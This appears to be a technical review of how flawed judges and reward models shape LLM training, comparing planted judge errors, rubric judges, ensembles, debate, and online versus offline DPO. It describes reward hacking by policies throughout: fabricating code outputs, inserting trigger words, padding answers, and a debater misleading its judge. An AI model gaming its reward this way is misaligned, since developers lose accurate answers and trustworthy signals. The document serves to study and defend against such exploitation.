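In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect judge of answers to arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which initially answered about 20% of the problems correctly.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
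| Random errors | Slower learning, usually a similar final accuracy |
| No credit for right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Credit for wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Credit for any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Credit for any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

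Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect judge, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

A policy can get around a false negative by giving right answers in another form. Finding that form takes some time, but then the reward again depends on being right. With a false positive, the policy learns to produce whatever triggers it. Once every answer contains the trigger, they all score 1 and the policy stops learning. "Certainly" did limited damage because the policy put it in front of otherwise normal reasoning. To get the reward for "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output instead of doing the calculation, so it unlearned arithmetic.

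The researchers therefore measured how good the answers containing a trigger were before training. They did this for many three-token triggers, computing the average advantage a perfect judge would have given those answers. Frequent triggers that came with worse answers caused collapse, and frequent ones that came with better answers caused a plateau. Less frequent triggers that came with worse answers tended to disappear. This last result is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers selected triggers found in 5 to 15% of the policy's answers and didn't test very rare ones.

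Egashira and colleagues also found a case where reducing a judge's error rate made training worse. The judge accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance above or below the right one. When they removed half of that range, so that the judge accepted errors on one side only, its initial false positive rate fell but the policy ended up less accurate, especially when the policy was OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

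False positives can harm training more than false negatives, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment with two judges whose false positive and false negative rates had the same sum. The policy reached 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the judge made no errors. One reason may be that most of the policy's answers were wrong. If 10% of answers are right, a 10% false positive rate reduces the advantage gap in GRPO by 31%, while a 10% false negative rate reduces it by 6%. The comparison reverses if 90% of answers are right. Plesner and colleagues warn that their experiments with unequal error rates can't show whether one kind of error is worse in general.

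Not every systematic false positive leads to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small code models against test suites that accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other tests. The errors were specific to individual tasks, so a trick that passed one faulty suite probably earned nothing on the others. A judge that accepts the same phrase on every prompt is far easier to exploit.

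### When withheld credit steers a policy

A policy may change how it writes to avoid false negatives. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the judge rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic, because the judge rewarded only correct answers. But if a judge rejects every answer to one kind of question, the policy can't learn to answer that kind.

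With graded scores, the distinction between granting and withholding credit can disappear. In GRPO, deducting 0.3 points from every answer without a citation has the same effect as adding 0.3 points to every answer with one, because subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.3-point difference between the two schemes. Either way, the policy learns to add citations whether or not the answer is right. Withholding credit is relatively safe only when an answer must still be good to earn any.

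This affects the choice between a fixed rule and a language model for checkable answers. On one mathematics benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers because of wording or notation, so *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck the answers that the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained policy's results and 6% to the time per step, but they note that nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

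### The same training with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, gives the most detailed comparison of judges on open-ended tasks. They first had several candidate judges apply rubrics to answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they planned to train. They then compared each verdict with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

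| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The percentages are shares of all criteria, and the remainder are criteria for which the judge wrongly withheld credit. The weaker judges erred mostly by giving credit wrongly.

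The researchers then trained the policy with GRPO in each domain, once with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and once with gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured how much of the policy's newly earned credit was undeserved:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge gives credit for it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. If the policy has gained credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel judges reject the one worth 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 0.3. Counting only new credit leaves out most of the errors the judge already made before training. Requiring all three panel judges to reject a criterion makes the estimate conservative.

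With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a judge that grades inconsistently gives some undeserved new credit by chance at every checkpoint. With the weak medical judge, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

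HealthBench provided a check with a different grader, GPT-4.1, and different rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but its table gives 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy considerably, and the main drawback was a lower peak followed by a decline.

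Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model examine 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and sort them into three types:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for two things, such as a cause and a treatment, and the judge accepts one.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge infers a claim or an explanation that the answer doesn't contain.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer is on the right topic or names a related concept, and the judge accepts this in place of the exact claim.

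The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more and more answers of a kind that the judge already graded too generously, and doesn't seem to have discovered an unusual trick.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. It is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric come to resemble those it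 writes with it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

The signal works only if the policy writes much better answers when it sees the rubric, as it did in these experiments. The panel scored the untrained model 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures how close the policy has come to answers written for that rubric. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so a different random seed might have moved the peaks.

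### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

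Without the rubric, the panel rated answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. A policy can therefore earn more by adding material, and loses little if some of that material is wrong. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't train with different proportions of these two kinds of criteria.

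The judges without the rubric are not ground truth either. They were instructed to look for padding and count false claims, which would have favoured shorter answers. The decline was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Still, a developer who checks a policy only with the training rubric would miss the decline, however good the judge is.

The strong judge reduced the damage. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Using a stronger judge and adding criteria for what an answer should avoid are therefore separate improvements, and a rubric like this one needs both.

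### Larger and better-trained judges

The simplest improvement is to use a stronger judge. In a programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues, a language-model judge read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. There was only one run with each judge.

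Accuracy thresholds from one task don't carry over to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on only 82.9% of medical criteria, still ended well above its starting score on HealthBench.

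A judge's size alone is a poor guide to how exploitable it is. In the panel comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B was much less accurate than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted the worthless strings from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Reasoning judges resist crude exploits better, but Liu and colleagues trained policies that learned to deceive both the reasoning judge and the reference judge.

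A developer can also retrain a judge on the outputs it wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge had accepted empty answers. Retraining the judge on strings it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A fresh search then found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time, so a longer run or a different policy might have found the remaining exploits.

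### Several judges at once

In 2023, Coste and colleagues reduced over-optimization by training several reward models as judges and penalising answers that the models disagreed on or that any of them scored low. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that such ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because reward models with similar training share some errors.

Modern judges share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine frontier judges was worth only about two independent votes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and a hundred would then be worth less than 2.3. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges failed in the same ways, which also suggests that a second judge would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

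How a developer combines the scores matters as much as how many judges there are. Suppose eight of nine judges accept a worthless phrase. Averaging their verdicts gives it a score of 0.89, which still strongly rewards a policy for using it. Taking the lowest score gives it zero, but this method also increases false negatives. If each judge independently rejects 5% of good answers, the lowest score will be zero for 37% of them. Taking the lowest score can be worthwhile when false positives are the greater danger, but it slows learning and doesn't prevent an exploit that all nine judges accept.

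Newer methods are designed to estimate and remove the errors that judges share. One did better than majority voting on most benchmarks, but another study found that such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. Gupta and Joshi point out that neither study used the combined judges in reinforcement learning. So little recent evidence supports using nine judges instead of one better judge.

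### Narrower criteria

More than a third of the undeserved credit came from partly met criteria, so an obvious remedy is to split them. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points asks for a cause and a treatment, and the judge gives all 6 points to an answer that names only the cause. If the criterion were split into two worth 3 points each, the same answer would get 3. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this change, and it wouldn't stop a judge from inferring unstated content.

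Indirect evidence favours asking the judge narrow questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge using a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but produced better policies when used for training. The criteria also have to be right. In another experiment they cite, rubrics written without a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one.

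Adding criteria need not take much more compute if the judge checks them all in one request. Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria this way, and asking about each one separately changed the judges' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points.

### Debate

In debate training, a second model looks for flaws in each answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes a version that a Google DeepMind team tested on competition mathematics. One model, Alice, writes a solution, and another, Bob, criticises it. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice is right, which determines the reward. After training, the developer uses only Alice's first answer, so Bob requires extra compute only during training.

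Without Bob, the judge's score kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off at a higher value. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training with the judge alone and the peak from training with the true answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

Debate makes false positives harder to exploit because a wrong answer has to survive criticism written specifically for it. But Bob also learned to exploit the judge by writing in capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The team had to limit the length of his visible criticism, and in preliminary experiments without the limit, Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject right answers, Alice's reward no longer depends on being right. The length limit may also prevent Bob from explaining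 subtle errors.

The team used mathematics because it could check the true answers, so it remains unclear how well debate works for advice or writing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with a more powerful judge as the reference, but that judge could have exploitable biases too. For now, adding debate is promising where a developer can check some answers independently, but relying on it instead of a better judge is risky where nobody can.

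### Can a judge be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that too much accuracy in a reward model can do harm. They trained T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models that assessed relevance, factuality or completeness. For each quality, they saved a reward model at different points in its training to get versions of different accuracy. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, and the researchers conclude that very accurate ones can lead to overfitting.

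The experiment can't support such a general conclusion. The most accurate reward models, all weak by today's standards, were right only 69% of the time for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness. The results therefore don't show what happens when accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

Measuring the policies is also a problem. Chen and colleagues graded them with separate reward models that were right 70%, 78% and 71% of the time, almost the same as the best training judges. When a policy trained with the most accurate judge got a lower grade, the cause may have been a worse policy or a grader's mistake.

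Picking the best result from many also favours the middle of the accuracy range. If a researcher compares ten reward models and accuracy makes no difference, the most accurate one will produce the best policy only one time in ten. A fairer test would compare average results across several runs at each level of accuracy.

For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows learning. But for factuality, the best policy came from a reward model with less variable scores than the most accurate one, so variance can't explain all of the results.

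The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the most accurate judge doesn't always train the best policy. The checklist judge and the one-sided arithmetic judge also support it. A developer should give up some accuracy only in exchange for another benefit, such as a judge that is harder to exploit or one that separates the policy's answers more clearly.

### Choosing under a fixed grading budget

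A developer with a fixed grading budget can start by comparing all the candidate judges with a trusted reference on a few hundred of the policy's own answers. The developer can then drop judges that often prefer the worse answer to a prompt. For the remaining judges, the useful result is a list of the answers they scored too highly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) makes a similar comparison for automatic checkers by counting the answers that a faulty checker accepts and a stricter one rejects.

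The developer can then check whether those answers share a feature that the policy could easily produce on any prompt. If they do, the developer can add it to other answers and measure how much their scores rise. A judge with scattered errors on 8% of answers is a better choice than one that errs on 1% because of a single phrase, unless the developer can remove the phrase or retrain the judge.

A team with a limited budget may have to choose between a long run with a weak judge and a shorter one with a strong judge. The HealthBench results of Mahmoud and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The policy trained with the weak judge scored 0.277 after 450 steps, and its best score was 0.293. The table shows how far the same grading budget would go with the strong judge at different prices.

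| Price of the strong judge relative to the weak one | Affordable steps | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 200 | 0.303 |
| 3 times | 150 | 0.285 |
| 4.5 times | 100 | 0.266 |

The strong judge is clearly the better buy at just over twice the weak judge's price. At three times the price, it beats the weak judge's final score but not its best score, which the developer could get only by knowing when to stop training. At 4.5 times the price, the weak judge is the better buy. These figures come from one run per judge and leave out the cost of generating answers. Including that cost would favour the shorter run.

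Another way to make a strong judge practical is to query it less often. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats rubric criteria like exam questions. A small network takes each criterion and estimates how difficult it is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. For each group of answers, the method has the judge apply the most informative criterion, updates its estimate of each answer's quality, and then picks the next criterion. Policies trained with half the usual number of verdicts had an average score within 0.1 points of that from ordinary GRPO with every criterion, though the researchers trained only once in each condition.

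Skipping criteria in this way could create a new weakness. When nearly every answer meets a criterion such as "contains no invented references", checking it gives the judge little information, so the method will tend to skip it. A policy could then start inventing references without losing reward. A developer who skips criteria should still check those that guard against serious faults, at least on a random sample of answers.

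Part of the budget should go to grading that the training judge can't influence. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect judge at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stopped improving too early, but the runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Occasional trusted grades are therefore worth using against mild exploits, but they can't make up for a judge that has a destructive exploit.

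Finally, the developer can give the best two or three candidates a short trial run and compare their exploitation rates. Measuring these rates takes few gradings compared with training. In each medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the training judge grade about a million answers. Having three panel judges grade 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints adds about 17,000 gradings, less than 2% as many, although each one costs more. If one candidate's rate climbs while another's stays flat, the second is the safer choice, even if it was slightly less accurate on the original answers.

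## Choosing between online and offline preference optimization

After choosing a judge, a developer can have it label a set of answer pairs once, before training starts, or keep grading new answers as the policy changes. The judge has the same biases either way, but the policy encounters them at different rates.

### The two procedures

Offline training with DPO has three steps:

1. Sample two or more answers to each prompt, often from the starting policy.
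2. Have the judge mark a better and a worse answer for each prompt.
3. Train the policy on these pairs, with no further sampling or judging.

DPO compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. β × log(π / π₀) acts as an implicit reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Two related methods change only the shape of the loss. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

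Online training repeats the cycle of writing answers, judging them and updating the policy, so each batch of answers comes from the latest policy. GRPO and PPO work this way. DPO can too, if each batch of pairs comes from the current policy.

A range of methods lies between online and offline training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this range by how many updates pass before the model that writes the answers is refreshed. Online training refreshes it after every update, and offline training never does. Iterated DPO refreshes it rarely. It trains on a whole dataset, samples new answers from the resulting model, labels them and trains again.

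Self-rewarding training is iterated DPO in which the policy is also the judge. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), each model after the first trained one starts from its predecessor and learns from pairs that the predecessor wrote and judged, so the judge also changes every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version that scores an answer by its log-probability under the current policy, so the loop favours whatever the model already tends to write.

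### How many pairs can carry the bias

A preference pair records which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much. If two answers are equally good and only one praises itself, a judge that adds 0.05 to the score for self-praise will prefer that answer as surely as a judge that adds 0.5. This bias can affect the label only when exactly one answer praises itself, because otherwise both scores are shifted equally or not at all. If a share p of answers praise themselves and the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, this happens in a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs.

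| Share of answers with the feature | Mixed pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 1,800 |
| 99% | 198 |

A fixed dataset of 10,000 pairs, sampled when 1% of answers contain self-praise, has 198 mixed pairs, in which only one answer contains it. That number stays the same however often the policy later praises itself. In online training, the rate of mixed pairs rises as self-praise spreads, peaks at 5,000 in 10,000 when half the answers contain it, and then falls. Suppose an online run starts at the same 1% rate and judges ten batches of 1,000 pairs, with the odds of self-praise doubling from each batch to the next. By the tenth batch, 84% of answers contain self-praise, and the run has produced about 2,500 mixed pairs, nearly thirteen times as many as the fixed dataset.

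The difference is larger for very rare features, which a fixed dataset can miss just as an audit can. If an exploit appears in one answer in 100,000, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including it, while an online run may still sample it later.

However, the way developers build pairs can raise the offline count. Many sample several answers per prompt and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which in effect runs best-of-n while building the dataset. With sixteen answers per prompt and a bonus large enough to always win, a 1% base rate gives about 1,485 mixed pairs instead of 198.

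A small number of mixed pairs also doesn't limit how far the feature can spread. If the pairs covered every possible answer, and the judge preferred one answer to another with probability σ(the difference in their scores), the best policy under DPO would be the exponential model's policy at pressure s = 1/β. Online training with a KL penalty has the same optimum. With a 0.5 bonus and s = 10, self-praise would rise from 1% to 60% in both cases, even though only 2% of the offline pairs are mixed. In practice, 198 mixed pairs give a weaker and noisier signal than 2,500, so offline training is more likely to miss the bias. But if the judge prefers the self-praising answer in all 198 and self-praise is easy to produce, the policy may learn it anyway.

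### Answers that no pair covers

Offline training has a weakness of its own, because the DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626 if the better answer doubles in probability while the worse one halves. It falls by the same amount if the better answer halves and the worse one drops to an eighth of its original probability, since the ratio between them again grows fourfold. In the second case, both answers lose probability, which must go to answers outside the pair that nobody has judged.

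Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which appears in no pair. They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy decision tree with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the training data, although the DPO results varied considerably between repeats.

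Their main experiment shows over-optimization without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries. They tried seven values of β for each of the three losses, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model deteriorated soonest, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

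Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this formula.

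In the same study, the researchers measured how much of what a policy had learned could be explained by answer length. On held-out posts, they regressed the change in each answer's log probability on the answer's length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, and more at every model size when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. Keeping the policy close to its starting point may therefore limit how much it changes without steering it towards quality. Under a tight budget, length can explain much of the variation without answers becoming much longer, because the total change is small. Adding a length penalty didn't prevent over-optimization in the 2.8B model.

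In online training, the judge scores the answers the policy currently writes. If training shifts probability to rambling or irrelevant answers and the judge scores them low for it, the next update makes them rarer. Offline training has no such correction. But if the judge scores the new answers highly for the wrong reason, online training reinforces them, so the correction depends on the judge's accuracy on answers it hasn't seen before.

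### Quality under the two methods

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline optimization at equal KL divergence on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter reference judge relabelled all the pairs. The offline policies learned directly from those labels. For the online policies, the researchers trained a 770-million-parameter judge on the same labels and used it to compare fresh answers. All the policies also had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

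Both methods eventually over-optimized. But at a given KL divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons under the reference judge, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness. The result is more convincing because the experiment's design favoured offline training. The offline policies learned directly from the reference judge's labels rather than from a smaller model trained to imitate them, and the researchers tried many more settings for offline training.

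To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The offline policies now saw the same answers with the same labels, but improved little except on the chat data. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the pairs only need to come from roughly the current policy. Pairs of excellent answers from a finished online policy were poor training data for the starting policy, which did better when at least one answer in each pair was its own.

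Offline policies also identified the preferred answer in dataset pairs more accurately than online policies did, but they wrote worse answers. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no useful relation between this accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. A developer can't use a falling DPO loss or rising pair accuracy as evidence that an offline run is still improving the policy.

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used the reward model Athene-RM-8B as the only training judge. They trained on 1,000 real user prompts and tested the policies on AlpacaEval, graded by GPT-4 with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4o.

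| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Language models graded both benchmarks, so some of the advantage could come from biases they share with the training judge. The mathematics results are harder to explain that way, because a rule-based checker both assigned the rewards and graded the test answers. On Math500, the untrained model scored 47.4, offline DPO 53.7 and online DPO 58.7. Semi-online DPO with 100 updates between refreshes scored 58.9, so refreshing more often didn't help there. On the open-ended prompts, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. That interval is about three passes through the 1,000 prompts, so these results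 don't show that iterated DPO with whole-dataset rounds would match online training on open-ended tasks.

Training online with the reward model also lowered the policy's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a drop that the chat benchmarks didn't reveal. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report the corresponding score for offline DPO, so it isn't clear whether offline training would have done less damage.

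### Bias under the two methods

Neither comparison establishes which method amplifies a judge's bias more. Tang and colleagues measured only win rates, so any bias in their reference judge would count as quality. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers to open-ended prompts generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, which they attribute to the reward model's preference for length, but they give no matching measurement for the offline run. There is some evidence that offline training also lengthens answers. In sample answers printed in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on a reward model's labels made two language models write more, with more bold text and more paragraphs.

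An experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and they paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs only the better answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the worse one did.

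The researchers trained one policy offline on these pairs with DPO. They also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train another policy online with PPO. The share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19.4% to about 100% under both methods. Between answers with similar content, PPO's reward model scored the one with the keyword higher in 76.9% of cases, and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%. Both methods learned almost the same bias from the same data, so training offline on a fixed dataset did not protect against it.

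This still doesn't settle which method is safer. Both policies reached the ceiling, so the final rates can't show which would have amplified a milder bias further, and Hahm and colleagues didn't compare the rates at equal KL divergence. The keyword spread because the researchers had tied it to quality, not because of a bias that originated in the judge. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of matched pairs.

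A test by Hahm and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many mixed pairs are enough to cause amplification. They mixed an ordinary preference dataset with pairs in which only the better answer had the keyword, trained reward models on the mixtures and used them for best-of-n. Amplification appeared when such pairs made up 5% of the data, but not at 3%. If answers are drawn independently and the judge always favours the one with the feature, a base rate of about 2.6% would produce 5% such pairs. The 198 pairs in the earlier example fall below that level. But the test covered only one keyword and one method of selection, so 3% may not be safe in other settings.

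None of these studies tracks a judge's own bias through both offline and online training at equal KL divergence, and no other known comparison does. A simple experiment would be to add a known bonus for some feature to one judge's scores, start both runs from the same policy with the same loss, and count how often the feature appears at equal KL divergence from that policy. For now, the claim that online training spreads judge biases faster is based on the exposure calculation, whereas experiments support its advantage in quality.

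### What changes between rounds

Between rounds, developers can refresh the answers, the judge or the reference policy, with different effects. New answers labelled by the same judge keep the data close to what the policy writes, but the labels still have the judge's bias. Relabelling old pairs with the same judge can at most reduce noise.

Retraining the judge addresses a different problem. Tang and colleagues found that their 770M judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers the judge had learned from. Labels from a trusted source on the policy's new answers can restore the judge's accuracy, but the timing matters. After each round, Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank fresh answers from the best policy, added them to the data, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its initial version. The keyword spread as before in the second and third rounds.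 It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely under control only in the fifth, when the win rate also rose more slowly.

The exposure calculation helps to explain the delay. Once nearly every answer contains the keyword, both answers in a new pair usually have it, so the pair carries no information about whether the keyword is desirable. Such pairs only dilute the old biased ones. If 99% of answers contain the keyword, only 198 of 10,000 pairs would be mixed, with the keyword in just one answer, so even a perfect judge would have few pairs with which to correct the policy. A developer could instead pair each new answer with one from the starting policy. If the keyword occurs in 99% of the new answers and 1% of the old ones, about 9,800 of the 10,000 pairs are mixed. This helps only if whoever labels the pairs doesn't favour the keyword, since otherwise nearly every pair would reinforce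 it.

Updating the reference policy between rounds makes the effect of the bonus accumulate. If a second round at s = 10, with the same 0.5 bonus, uses the first round's policy with 60% self-praise as its reference, self-praise reaches 99.6%, the same as after one round at s = 20. If the reference policy is unchanged, the second round's target is still 60%.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, observed something similar without a judge. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated DPO in which the latest model's answers were always preferred to the original model's. The traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, but mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model. Restarting reset both the weights and the reference policy, so the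 experiment doesn't show which mattered more. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, however, a fixed reference policy made a collapse in answer length more likely.

### When each choice is reasonable

Offline training makes sense when labels are expensive, when the judge has known weaknesses, or when nobody can watch the run closely. Its main safety advantage is that the developer can inspect all the training data beforehand. For each feature the judge may favor, the developer can count the pairs where only the answer labeled better has it and the pairs where only the one labeled worse does. If the first count is much higher, the developer can read those pairs, relabel them with a better judge or leave some out. The pairs should come from the policy being trained, and the run needs several early checkpoints because some of Rafailov and colleagues' models peaked early.

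Online training is the better choice when quality matters most and the judge has withstood a search for exploits, especially if the developer can check some answers independently during the run. It is a poor choice when the judge has an exploit that works on every prompt, because the run will keep sampling answers until one triggers the exploit.

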